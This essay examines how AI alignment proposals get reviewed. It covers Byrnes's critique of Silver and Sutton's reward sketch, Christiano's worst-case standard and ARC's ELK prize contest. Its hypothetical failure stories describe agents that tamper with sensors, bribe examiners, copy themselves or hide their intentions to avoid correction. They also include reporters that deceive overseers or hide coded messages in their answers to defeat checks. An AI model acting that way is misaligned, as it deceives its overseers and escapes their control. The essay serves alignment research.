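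This rule puts the burden of proof on the builder by turning the gap into an assumption: somebody will find a measure of how understandable an AI is, and the AI can't fake a high score on it. The breaker can now do what Demski asks of breakers and describe a plausible world in which that assumption is false. The builder then has to supply the measure or argue that somebody will find it. Without this rule, the builder could leave the step open and ask the breaker to show that no clever idea exists, which nobody can do.

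The rule is reasonable partly because the builder can fill the gaps with less work than the breaker. In the honesty example, the builder can settle the four choices in four sentences, while a breaker who spends three hours on each of the 81 readings needs 243 hours. But the rule works against promising research directions, which are vague because the research hasn't happened yet. A builder who can't fill the gaps has an unfinished proposal, which people may still have good reason to work on.

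Breakers can be vague too. Christiano has pointed out that "the algorithm fails and then it turns out you die" is always a plausible story. At the other extreme, a breaker would have to specify every parameter of the imagined AI, perhaps a billion of them. Christiano settles for something in between. He fills in whatever detail seems doubtful, but only a limited number of times before he accepts that the story is plausible enough. Builders could fairly ask for the same limit on how often they must add detail to a proposal.

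One researcher objected to relying on concrete versions at all. In this researcher's deliberately uncharitable summary, Christiano's method assumes that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem is not the hard part, and automatically fails when it is. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant that people can discuss examples of a difficulty, say why it defeats particular approaches, and change their minds if the difficulty doesn't appear where they expected. He did not mean "formal". The researcher said they basically accepted this.

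The exchange suggests that a builder can meet the burden without mathematics. A builder who can't give an informal example of the idea at work should probably expect critics to wait for one.

### How to restate a proposal

When the author hasn't filled the gaps, a critic can do it in five steps:

1. List the choices that the author has left open.
2. Choose the options that make the proposal strongest.
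3. Write the result as an algorithm or a training plan, including what the developers measure and reward.
4. Look for a counterexample to it.
5. Ask the author whether the reading is fair.

In the second step the critic attacks the strongest version of the proposal, even if a weaker one would be easier to refute. Refuting the strongest version usually refutes the weaker ones too, but refuting the version with crowd workers is little evidence against the version with experts and AI assistants. The safest version may also be the least useful. For example, an AI that only answers questions is safer than one that acts on its own, but it does less. A critic who suspects that the author needs both safety and usefulness may have to write out two readings and show that neither provides both.

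The third step often exposes choices that the critic missed in the first. For example, nobody can turn "the AI learns from human feedback" into a program without deciding who gives the feedback, when they give it, and whether the AI can influence them.

### Training stories

In 2021 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger suggested a standard form for proposals of this kind, which he called a training story. It consists of a training goal, which describes the system that developers want, and a training rationale, which explains why their training should produce it. *How the frame of training stories improves my thinking* describes the process as stating the goal, stating the rationale, and then evaluating both.

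*Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* uses training stories to restate OpenAI's plan to train AI systems to do alignment research. It calls the plan "pretty vague", chooses an optimistic reading, and warns that OpenAI's real intentions might differ.

| Part of the story | What the builder has to explain | The critic's reading of OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: specification | What the system is, and ideally how it works inside | A language model that does alignment research and has no goals of its own |
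| Goal: desirability | Why people should want this system | It helps to align later systems, and without goals it avoids the dangers of AI agents |
| Rationale: constraints | What training requires of any system it produces | It must do well on a training signal that people produce with the help of AI evaluators |
| Rationale: nudges | Why training should produce this system and not another that meets the same requirements | The task is narrow, and weaker assistants help to develop and test stronger ones |

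A critic then asks whether each half is safe and competitive. "Competitive" means roughly that the system would be powerful enough, and cheap enough to train, for developers to choose it.

The critic's main finding was that the first row described only behaviour. OpenAI had said what the assistant should do but not what kind of algorithm it might be running. The last row was also weak, because the critic couldn't find a precise account of the training signal or of why a good signal would be enough. The critic also doubted that a system able to advance alignment research would stay narrow, especially if it took over more and more of the research.

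The critic then conceded that the main finding might be harsh, since a research assistant is meant to help with questions that people can't yet answer. OpenAI might hope to use weak assistants safely without knowing how they work, then use them to understand stronger ones. The critic asked for a better argument that this is possible, which gave OpenAI something much more specific to answer than a complaint about vagueness.

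*A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories*, a summary from a 2022 research programme that Hubinger did not check, gives further examples. One is an AI that learns to imitate a person who has copies of the AI and tools for inspecting it. Part of the AI's job is to say whether systems like itself are safe. Filling in the form revealed that the AI can't take in all the numbers that make up a system of its own size, so it would have to inspect the system in sections and pass summaries to other copies of itself.

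Another example is a plan to train AI in environments that reward cooperation while people inspect it with transparency tools, which show what happens inside a model. The summary's writer found loose arguments that such an AI would cooperate, but no description of an internal algorithm that would keep it cooperative in new situations. The writer concluded that rewarding cooperation might still be useful but was far from sufficient, and that a better plan was needed.

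An empty row in the form shows the critic where to ask for detail. It isn't a counterexample, because the author may have a good answer. The form also assumes that safety depends on knowing roughly how the finished system works inside, which not everyone accepts. A member of ARC has said that the group is comfortable with not understanding much of an AI's thinking, as long as it can get answers to a narrow set of questions about whether an action's consequences are good. A builder with that view could leave the first row half empty on purpose.

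### The Era of Experience

A recent restatement concerns a proposal by Silver and Sutton (2025), two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own interactions with the world. They want to base rewards on measurable results, such as a user's exam marks or resting heart rate, rather than on an expert's opinion of what the agent is about to do.

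An agent that pursued one fixed measurement would be hard to steer, so Silver and Sutton sketch an alternative in two paragraphs. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs a single number as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Users also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback gradually adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback at the top and measured signals below. They expect that people could correct a bad reward step by step, for instance before an agent that makes paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. They also say that other approaches may be possible and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

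In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning agents of this kind, tried to work out what the proposal would mean as a program. He reprinted the relevant passage of the chapter so that readers could compare it with his version, and added remarks Silver had made on a podcast.

Byrnes first attacked a simple reading, in which the reward is some fixed combination of signals. If the agent gains reward from steps on a fitness tracker, it could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise endlessly. If the reward is the score on a Spanish exam in five years, the agent could accumulate money and make copies of itself in case they prove useful, or bribe the examiner. On the podcast, Silver had suggested that people would signal distress and the system would adapt. Byrnes replied that an agent rewarded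 for happy signals could gain by forcing people to produce them, or by altering people so that they do.

Byrnes expected the pair to object that they had something more sophisticated in mind, so he built a stronger reading. In it, the user can press two buttons, marked "good" and "bad". The main agent's reward function contains a second, smaller learning system that tries to earn presses of the "good" button. It does this by choosing how much the main reward depends on each of, say, 100 measurements, from the user's body weight to a company's profits. Byrnes marked this reading as a guess, with "a big 'if'!".

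Even if each weight had only two possible settings, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible rewards, or about 10³⁰. Byrnes argued that every one of them leads to dangerous behaviour, so choosing between them is useless, and called the whole range "a 100-dimensional snake pit". This kind of argument spares the critic from checking each reward, which would be impossible. But he supported it with a handful of examples, so a builder could still ask for an argument that covers the rest.

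Byrnes's snake pit also leaves out the changing reward, which is the feature Silver and Sutton rely on most. No fixed position of a steering wheel will keep a car on a winding road, but a driver can stay on the road by continually turning the wheel. In the same way, a series of rewards might be safe even if each would be disastrous on its own, provided people correct the agent in time.

Byrnes answers this earlier in his essay. Developers now fix misbehaving agents by switching them off, changing the reward and trying again. He thinks this will keep working until an agent is good enough at planning to treat the correction as another obstacle. Such an agent might hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere before anyone reacts. The disagreement therefore depends much less on the 100 measurements than on whether people will still be able to correct a very capable agent, though the original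 sketch didn't make this easy to see.

Byrnes believes that some suitable reward function and training environment probably exist, and he asked Silver and Sutton to publish pseudocode (a program outline in structured plain language) for theirs. By 25 April 2025 Sutton had replied on X, and Byrnes had answered him there.

### How restatement goes wrong

The most common risk is creating a straw man. Soares once criticised a series of research programmes, partly through imagined dialogues with the researchers, several of whom objected in the comments. One said that getting an AI to ask people about ambiguous data was a minor part of his group's methods, and that he had repeatedly tried to play it down. Another, who wrote most of an appendix on alignment in a paper about truthful AI, said that they had never offered truthfulness as a plan for the central problems. A member of ARC said that the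 group didn't expect ELK to reveal whether an AI was being deceptive, because the AI might not know.

Another commenter said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases. This commenter wanted critics to quote the published text so that readers can check the reasoning against it, but didn't think critics must be able to state a view as well as its holder can. Other readers were glad that Soares had engaged seriously with so many people's work, and the objections did correct the record.

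A restatement can also create a straw man by leaving out part of the proposal. One critic restated a plan to supervise an AI by reading its step-by-step reasoning, and found several fatal problems. The critic admitted in a footnote that the original plan had assumed trustworthy tests, which the restatement left out. Those tests may be the hardest part of the plan to supply, but omitting them changes the plan being criticized.

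Authors can make a vague proposal harder to attack by switching between readings of it. The summary of Yudkowsky's views describes builders who never say what task their AI is for. They picture a powerful AI when somebody objects that it would be useless, and a weak one when somebody objects that it would be dangerous. They may not notice the switch, because each answer is reasonable on its own. Changing a proposal after a counterexample is fine, as long as the builder admits that the old version failed and lets the breaker try every earlier counterexample on the new one.

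A critic who restates a proposal also does the builder's work. The builder gets a clearer plan without further effort if the reconstruction holds up, and can disown it if it fails. Byrnes had his own reason to do this work, since he was already working on the same problem. One commenter on Soares's post preferred pinning down a doomed idea to leaving it vague, because some of the pieces might be useful in a better one.

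A critic can save time by sending the author the list of open choices before reconstructing the proposal. In the honesty example, the critic would ask four questions before spending three hours on any one of the 81 readings.

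## Deciding when a proposal counts as broken

When a critic describes how a specific version of a proposal would fail, reviewers have to decide whether the failure story is good enough. Builders often reply that the story is far-fetched, and they are often right. Whether a far-fetched story can still refute the proposal depends on the reviewers' standard.

### The worst-case standard

Christiano uses one of the strictest standards. In *My research methodology*, he seeks training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story of "egregious" misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He rejects a method if there is even one such story, or one in which the method is safe but so expensive that developers who skip it get ahead. He doesn't ask how probable the story is, because most ways of avoiding misalignment depend on facts nobody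 knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He wants a method that works however those facts turn out.

Under the worst-case standard, any plausible failure story defeats a proposal, however improbable the story is. In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a story is compelling enough for him to go back to looking for algorithms. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar.

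A builder can still prove a story implausible, as happened with one of Christiano's own failure stories. It concerned a proposal called imitative generalization, in which developers search for a model of the world that people can understand and that helps them predict the AI's data, such as the next pixel of a video. People could then use the model to tell whether someone has hacked a camera. In the failure story, the best model simulates everything atom by atom, including the computer that stores the data, and reads the data straight off the simulated computer. Facts about how the atoms make up cameras and people wouldn't improve the predictions, so the model leaves them out and can't answer people's questions.

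Christiano then noticed a contradiction in the story, since no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains it. But an AI could cause the same problem by using a model that is only somewhat lower-level than people's, or one that is alien but simpler. He decided that something like this could probably happen, and went back to improving the proposal. A builder who finds a contradiction therefore protects the proposal only until the breaker repairs the story.

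Another commenter tried to place Christiano's standard on a scale of strictness. A lax reviewer accepts any proposal that comes with a story about how it works. A more careful one tries hard to think of failures and accepts the proposal if failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome. Christiano accepts it only if he can't think of a plausible failure, and a still stricter reviewer would reject it over any physically possible failure. The commenter pointed out that the strictest reviewers become hard to tell apart if "plausible" is defined loosely enough. Christiano agreed, but saw no need to draw a firm line as long as the most plausible remaining failure keeps getting less plausible.

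Few proposals are likely to pass. Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that does, so by his estimate it is at least as likely that every proposal ends up broken. The label "broken" would then not help in choosing between them, although he would also count a good general explanation of why they all fail as a success.

Christiano also doesn't drop a proposal as soon as it breaks. Shah reminded him of an early objection to iterated amplification, which trains AI assistants to help the human judges. People had doubted that it could translate between two languages using people who know only one of them. Shah thought Christiano's later argument about events off camera mostly restated this objection more clearly and generally. Christiano replied that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how amplification might fail, but until mid-2017 he thought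 something like it could work without too many big changes. If Shah is right, critics need clarity as much as builders do, because the objection had been around for years before a clearer version helped to change anyone's research.

A low bar for counting a proposal as broken can help or hurt obscure proposals. It helps them relative to clear proposals, which become easier to break because one coherent story of failure is enough. This widens the gap described by the escape argument. But a low bar also lets critics assume the worst about whatever a plan leaves unspecified, as Christiano did when he supposed that the digital neuroscientists might think of nothing clever. Which effect is larger depends on whether reviewers accept that kind of counterexample.

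### The diamond and the camera

ARC ran the fullest public test of the worst-case standard in early 2022, a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The contest used the diamond vault scenario from the original report by Christiano and colleagues.

An AI operates the vault's traps and other machinery. As in Christiano's example of training by human feedback, it chooses the plan whose predicted camera footage looks best to people, and that plan may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor, the part of the AI that predicts what the camera will show, must somehow represent the tampering. If people could ask the predictor whether the diamond was still there, they could reject the plan without understanding it.

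The developers therefore add the reporter, which can read the predictor's internal calculations, and train it to answer questions on simple cases, such as a weak AI running the vault, where people can be confident about what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would score perfectly in this training. The honest reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator, translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude.

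If a robber escapes with the diamond and leaves perfect fake footage, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel any of the simple cases, training will even favour the simulator, because it copies their mistake.

To find a counterexample, the breaker needs a definite picture of how the AI reasons. In the ELK report, the predictor is a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on certain others, and people reason with a different Bayes net. Christiano and his co-authors accept that real AI is messier. But their picture is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so they reject any training strategy that would fail if the picture were accurate, "regardless of how likely that is".

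The breaker can use an improbable world, but the standard for the failure itself is much stricter. The breaker has to show that the AI understood the question, that its answer was plainly wrong, and that it knew the answer was wrong. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off makes a good test case, but one who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years does not, because people could argue about whether anyone had stolen it. Christiano and his co-authors report that they are very rarely unsure whether a counterexample defeats a strategy.

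### The prize rule

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposed training strategy that handled every counterexample on ARC's list, so that the breaker would "need to specify something new about the test case" to defeat it. Entrants did not have to solve ELK to win. A proposal that ARC hadn't already considered could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

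The list described nine features of a difficult world. In such a world, translating the AI's concepts into human ones can be arbitrarily complicated, while simulating a person stays comparatively easy. The reporter can sometimes predict what a person will believe before it can determine what is true. After successful tampering, there may be no action that would reveal it. Entrants had to submit a proposal that worked in a world with all nine features, or argue that some were impossible or couldn't occur together.

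ARC awarded a total of $11,000 to four earlier proposals and added the counterexamples that defeated them to its list. It warned that it might add more during the contest if several people submitted similar ideas, and that later entries would have to address the new counterexamples.

ARC tried to discourage vague proposals. People could submit a broad idea if they included their own counterexample to the whole category, or one specific version that ARC could understand precisely. Otherwise, they had to explain the proposal clearly enough for ARC to see how to carry it out without wondering whether that was what they meant. Someone who sent a rough outline might hear that it qualified, that it needed to be clearer, or that ARC couldn't easily understand it. The contest also largely removed the problem of neglect, because ARC had committed to evaluating submissions.

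*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000. ARC was surprised by the quality of the entries and hadn't expected so many people to arrive at the same ideas, most of which it had already considered.

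The awards seem to have become harder to win. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals in the first round and awarded $70,000. That is about $2,300 per proposal, compared with about $1,200 for later proposals. A growing list of counterexamples could explain the drop, but so could weaker entries. The organisers also admit that their standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

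A proposal could win a prize in the contest and still be broken. ARC describes counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, which cover about 90% of the entries, so nearly every entry was broken by the worst-case standard. The prizes went to entries that required a new counterexample.

### Reading fewer of the predictor's activations

One family of entries tried to detect the human simulator by restricting which activations it could read. Activations are the numbers a neural network calculates as it runs. The simulator needs the ones that hold the predicted footage, while the honest reporter needs earlier ones, where the predictor computed what happened to the diamond.

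Christiano and colleagues had already considered a version of this. They let the reporter choose which activations to read, but penalised it according to how much calculation the predictor needed to produce them. They also penalised the reporter's own calculations, so that it couldn't avoid the first penalty by reading only the earliest activations and redoing the rest itself. If a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips, the honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether a person will ever see a clue, so its penalty is larger.

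The breaker replied with a scenario in which a more careful robber first tampers with the camera, so well that nobody will ever notice, and then steals the diamond only if the theft will go undetected. At the moment of tampering, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the theft will happen, but it has enough information to show that people will believe the diamond is safe. A bad reporter can therefore answer as soon as it can determine either what is true or what people will believe. It stops early, gets a smaller penalty than the honest reporter, and reports that the diamond is safe.

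Some contest entrants varied the idea by penalising the reporter for the number of activations it read, but letting it choose different ones for each case. Others trained a second network on the activations the reporter had chosen, and penalised the reporter if this network could reconstruct the footage. Both versions fail for much the same reason as the original, because it sometimes takes fewer activations to work out what people will believe than to work out the truth.

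Another version let the reporter read only a small, fixed set of activations for each question. The breaker then imagines a predictor that stores its knowledge as a list of claims in some internal language. Where it stores a fact depends on the order in which it inferred things, so nobody can say beforehand where to look. An honest reporter limited to fixed activations might be unable to answer most questions.

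A third approach was to train many reporters, each with a random selection of activations, in the hope that some selections would be enough for honest answers but not for simulating a person. This can fail if simulation needs far fewer activations than honest answers do. In a hypothetical example, each selection has a 90% chance of including any given activation. Honest answers need 100 particular activations, and simulation needs any one of ten other groups of five. About one selection in 38,000 allows honest answers (0.9¹⁰⁰), and about 99.99% of those also allow simulation.

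Under the prize rule, ARC had to decide which of these counterexamples were new. The counterexample to reporters that choose their own activations wasn't technically the same as the careful robber, but it had "identical structure", and the organisers found it a little ambiguous whether to award a prize. They thought it fortunate that most of the entries "included other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample", though they don't describe those ingredients.

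### Continuous answers, and a doubtful counterexample

Another idea is for developers to penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The first attempt takes one second, the next half a second, then a quarter, and so on. The camera catches the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The honest reporter answers almost identically about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened. The human simulator reports nine thefts and then, after a tiny change in the robber's speed, reports that the diamond is safe.

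The proposal would need a way to measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is to compare the predictor's activations. The breaker imagines a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the honest reporter's answers would change abruptly, and the simulator's could easily be smoother.

Developers might train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, but nobody knows whether such a representation exists in general. Small differences can also grow quickly in the world itself, as when a slight change in a ball's momentum puts it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC hadn't found or seen a definition of continuity that avoids these problems.

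Sam Marks, the only winner listed for this family, received $20,000 in the first round, the largest prize of the contest. In ARC's summary, the proposal has one main idea, which a reader can grasp from the story of the screen. The counterexample is just as short. A simple idea could therefore win as much money as any other in the contest, although the summary may be much simpler than his submission.

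The organisers doubted their own counterexample to one family of proposals. The entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state into a summary detailed enough to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the footage. In the counterexample, the breaker supposes that the AI makes the summary by simulating a person, working out what that person would believe, and recording only that. The most naive way to do this involves listing every possible world, and the organisers weren't sure that any computer could do it. They also accepted that the proposal seems to make a bad reporter's job harder.

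The counterexample works only if some approximation exists that takes little compute. Such approximations exist in some settings, but assuming that one exists in general is a further pessimistic assumption. A reviewer who treats every counterexample as plausible until someone disproves it will call this proposal broken, even though the breaker hasn't shown that the bad reporter is possible.

### Did the prize rule reward added parts?

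The remark about "other ingredients" supports the suspicion that the prize rule rewards complexity, since an entrant may be able to add parts to a flawed idea until the old counterexample no longer quite fits. Suppose, for illustration, that each added part, however pointless, has an independent 10% chance of upsetting some detail of a listed counterexample. With five such parts, the chance that at least one does so is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

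On a kinder reading, the listed counterexamples were real obstacles and the added parts were ways to get past them. ARC names 28 winners or teams, one of them in two families, and readers can compare what the breaker had to assume in each case.

| What the entry does | Winners or teams listed | What the breaker supposes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards answers that are useful to another AI | 16 | The reporter can hide a code in facts that the footage leaves open |
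| Penalises reading many activations | 6 | What people will believe takes fewer activations to work out than the truth |
| Trains a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | 3 | A stronger predictor adopts a wholly new way of predicting |
| Compresses the predictor's state | 2 | The AI can cheaply compress by simulating a person |
| Penalises abrupt changes in answers | 1 | The predictor's own representation is abrupt |
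| Alters the predictor's state to change one answer, then checks the others | 1 | The reporter recognises the alteration and reads it as a coded instruction |

The largest family gives the best evidence, because ARC describes both a plain version and an improved one. The entrants hoped that honest answers would carry useful information in an especially simple form, so they rewarded the reporter if another AI could use its answers, for instance to guess the predictor's activations. In the plain version, the reporter can cheat by hiding messages in its answers. It can choose between two ways of phrasing the same answer, or give arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. A thousand such binary choices can carry a thousand bits. The organisers thought that channels like these are essentially always available, so they gave the plain version only an honorable mention.

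Some entrants added parts to their proposals to stop the reporter from encoding messages in its answers. They discarded the answers' wording, asked only questions with few possible answers, or checked that answers to different questions were consistent, so that the reporter couldn't choose each answer independently. The breaker then had to assume that these checks left answers about some facts unconstrained, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and that the reporter could easily encode messages in those answers.

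Developers could avoid the problem of the moon by asking only relevant questions, but wherever tampering is possible, the footage always leaves some questions unanswered, including whether anyone has tampered. The Alignment Research Center called this a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world" and awarded prizes.

The added parts were therefore worth at least $4,000 to an entrant. An outsider can check that each one removed a particular way of cheating, and the improved proposals fail in fewer imaginable worlds than the plain one. This supports the kinder reading for the largest family, but it doesn't settle the matter for the entries about activations, because an outsider can't tell whether their ingredients had a similar effect.

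The suspicious reading also gets some support from how the organisers had to apply the rule. They could refuse a prize when an added part changed only the details of an old counterexample, but they first had to understand what the part did. A reviewer who can't tell whether the old counterexample still applies may decide that the entry needs a more complex one, and the entrant then wins a prize.

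One of ARC's own counterexamples works in a similar way. Some entrants proposed to recognise the human simulator by testing how easily developers could convert it into a good predictor of human behaviour. The breaker imagines a simulator with deliberately scrambled workings. It gives the same bad answers, but nobody can convert it into anything else, so it passes the test. These entries received honorable mentions at most, because scrambling easily beat the test.

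### What the results leave out

The contest results don't show whether reviewers break clear entries more often than unclear ones. The organisers sorted the entries by the counterexamples that defeated them, decided not to post all the submissions, and published no ratings of length or clarity. Someone with access to all 197 could rate them for clarity without knowing the outcomes. Since nearly all of them were broken, the useful comparison would be between the ratings of entries that won prizes and those that didn't.

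It would also help to know how many entrants heard that ARC couldn't easily understand their proposals, but the published results don't include that number. About 10% of the entries fall outside the families that ARC describes. Some of those may have been too obscure to classify, but they may equally have been unusual ideas.

The organisers say they made many fuzzy judgement calls on the awards. They expect that they made plenty of mistakes, which they had no time to correct. They also say that missing a prize isn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value, because many entries with interesting ideas didn't deal with every listed counterexample. Those entries would have included any whose idea would work in most realistic worlds but not in a world with all nine features.

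### Turner's objection and Demski's reply

The alignment researcher Alex Turner was the commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* who complained about builders retreating into a contorted corner. His example also involves a diamond. Developers first train a network to predict and imitate data, then reward it for approaching a diamond but not for approaching other objects. A breaker would point out that this reward could equally well teach the AI to go to diamonds or to do whatever makes the training process give out reward. If the AI learned to seek reward, it might later manipulate the people or machinery that hand it out.

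Turner conjectured that the network would start with a concept of diamonds but without a detailed model of its own training. The first rewards would then strengthen the diamond concept, and once that concept was producing the right behaviour, later training would do little to strengthen a model of the training process. He accepted that this argument might fail.

Turner complained that critics tend to stop at the breaker's objection, when they could ask which training settings would lead the AI to model the feedback process and run experiments to narrow down the answer. He thought that people who had to choose a scheme tomorrow should add up the dangers as they now appear. But people who are deciding which approach is promising, and can still gather evidence, don't have to treat their present uncertainty as permanent.

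Demski's post already allows for probability. The builder can argue that a proposal is very likely to be safe, and can answer a counterexample by stating an assumption that makes it improbable. The breaker can respond that one unlikely case suggests many others like it, which may together be too probable to ignore. Demski also warned against reading counterexamples as predictions. For example, researchers argue only that reward by itself can't rule out an AI seizing control of its own reward signal, but a reader could mistake this for a confident prediction that AIs trained by reward will do so.

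In his reply to Turner, Demski imagined a builder who assumes that at least one of several coins will come up heads. The breaker objects that they might all come up tails. With ten coins, that happens about once in a thousand tries, which may be too often if the result is a catastrophe, but with billions of coins the risk is negligible. A literal worst-case standard would let the breaker win with any number of coins. Demski would instead have the two players work out the probability, and if an experiment could test the assumption, the builder could run it next.

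He also described adversarial review as a search through a tree of proposals. A counterexample lowers the estimated value of a branch, but a careful searcher returns to that branch if the others turn out worse. Demski suspected that Turner had seen people forget to go back. He was tempted to treat this as a flaw in his own use of the method.

Turner largely accepted the reply. He sketched an exchange that seemed productive to him. The breaker suggests that the AI might come to care about reward itself, and the builder admits the possibility but argues that the risk is low. The breaker then asks what kind of training algorithm the builder has in mind and raises a more specific worry. Turner had not separated the ideal method from the way he remembered people practising it, and thought he should be criticising the practice, though not necessarily Demski's own. He also agreed with Demski's guess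 that most of Turner's point was about using experiments to reduce uncertainty.

They still disagreed about how much experiments on present systems can establish. Demski thinks that people may get only one chance with a dangerous AI, and he is reluctant to generalise from today's networks to far more capable ones. He expects a large enough network to contain, even before training, smaller networks that model the training process, which training would have to actively push against. Turner replied that early training strengthens simple features, much as image-recognition networks first learn to detect edges, and that these features steer later learning. He added that Demski's argument would be an objection to any measure of error used in training, even a perfect one.

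Demski would regard the worry about hidden deception as basically solved if people had a measure of simplicity that they had good reason to think excludes networks that model their own training. As far as he knew, people had tried to argue for such a measure, but nobody had succeeded. The ELK entrants similarly needed a penalty that applies to the human simulator but not to the honest reporter, yet ARC's list includes worlds in which the simulator is simpler. An entrant would have had to show that such worlds are impossible, whereas a builder in Demski's version of the game could try to show that they are improbable.

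## What it means that nobody has broken a proposal

Reviewers broke nearly every entry in ARC's contest, but most alignment proposals never go through a contest. Often nobody has published a counterexample to them. How much that counts in a proposal's favour depends on how likely critics were to find a flaw if there was one.

### Working out the probability

In a group of N proposals, let p be the share that are sound, meaning that they would work. The detection rate, d, is the probability that review finds the flaw in a flawed proposal. The false break rate, e, is the probability that reviewers treat a sound proposal as refuted. Turner's complaint about far-fetched counterexamples is partly a claim that e is high.

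The group contains pN sound proposals. Reviewers wrongly reject a share e of these, which leaves p(1 − e)N. The group also contains (1 − p)N flawed proposals, and reviewers miss a share 1 − d of these, which leaves (1 − p)(1 − d)N. Together these make up the unbroken proposals, so the probability that an unbroken proposal is sound is

p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Written as odds, it separates what people believed beforehand from what review adds:

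odds after review = odds before review × (1 − e) / (1 − d)

If nobody examines the proposals, d and e are both zero, the last fraction is 1, and the lack of a counterexample is not evidence for or against a proposal. The same is true whenever d equals e, because reviewers then reject sound and flawed proposals equally often. If e is larger than d, they reject sound proposals more often than flawed ones, so surviving review is evidence against a proposal.

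### A hundred clear proposals and a hundred obscure ones

Nobody has measured p, d or e for alignment proposals, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose builders put forward 100 clear proposals and 100 obscure ones, 10% of each kind are sound, and reviewers never reject a sound proposal.

Let d be the chance that critics would find a flaw in a proposal if it had one. Suppose d is 0.9 for a clear proposal. For an obscure one, d is lower partly because critics may never read it, since reviewing it takes a long time and earns them little credit. If there is a 0.4 chance that anybody reviews it and a 0.5 chance that a reviewer finds the flaw, d is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

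Reviewers refute 81 of the 90 flawed clear proposals, which leaves 9 flawed and 10 sound. So 53% of the 19 unbroken clear proposals are sound. Reviewers refute only 18 of the 90 flawed obscure proposals, which leaves 72 flawed and 10 sound. So 12% of the 82 unbroken obscure proposals are sound.

Obscure proposals made up half of the original 200 but 81% of the 101 unbroken ones. A funder who picked an unbroken proposal at random would get a sound one only about one time in five. If the funder picked only from the clear unbroken proposals, the chance would be slightly more than half.

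Surviving review multiplies a clear proposal's odds of being sound by 10, but an obscure proposal's odds by only 1.25. An obscure proposal's chance of being sound therefore rises from 10% before review to 12% after surviving it.

The tilt toward obscure proposals grows if builders imitate what survives. Suppose the next 200 proposals have the same mix as the 101 survivors, so about 162 are obscure and 38 are clear, and 10% of each kind are again sound. After review, about 133 obscure proposals and 7 clear ones are unbroken, so 95% of the unbroken proposals are obscure. The share of unbroken proposals that are sound falls from 20% to 14%, even though nobody has become worse at building or reviewing.

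This result assumes that imitators copy a proposal's style without copying what makes it sound, as when a builder borrows heavy notation but not the idea behind it. If instead each copy is sound whenever the original was, and reviewers get a fresh chance to find each flaw, the obscure share rises only to 86% and the sound share to 25%. Further rounds would remove more of the flawed proposals. But assuming a fresh chance is generous, since reviewers may well overlook the same flaw twice.

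### What would change the result

| Assumptions | Unbroken clear proposals that are sound | Unbroken obscure proposals that are sound | Obscure share of unbroken proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 53% | 12% | 81% |
| Somebody reviews every obscure proposal | 53% | 18% | 74% |
| Reviewers reject half of the sound clear proposals | 36% | 12% | 85% |
| 47% of obscure proposals are sound from the start | 53% | 53% | 82% |

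Guaranteeing a review for every obscure proposal raises d only from 0.2 to 0.5, because a reviewer still misses half of the flaws. If four people review each obscure proposal, and each has an even chance of finding the flaw independently of the others, d is 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94 and 64% of the unbroken proposals are sound, a higher share than for clear proposals. Additional reviewers can therefore make up for obscurity, though four reviewers with the same training are unlikely to be independent.

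False breaks cause sound proposals to be overlooked. If reviewers reject half of the sound clear proposals, only 14 clear proposals remain unbroken, and 5 of those are sound. The other 5 sound ones are among the 86 broken proposals, where few people will look for them. An unbroken clear proposal is still three times as likely to be sound as an unbroken obscure one. Reviewers would have to reject seven of every eight sound clear proposals to make the two equally likely to be sound.

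The conclusion fails if obscure proposals are much more likely to be sound to begin with. In the example, an unbroken proposal of either kind would deserve the same trust only if 47% of all obscure proposals were sound, compared with 10% of clear ones. Obscure proposals may be somewhat sounder, because a hard problem may need a complicated solution, and a builder who has worked through two hundred pages of mathematics may have found and fixed many flaws in private. But Demski's reason for wanting few assumptions suggests that long proposals fail more often. Nobody has the data to settle which kind is sounder.

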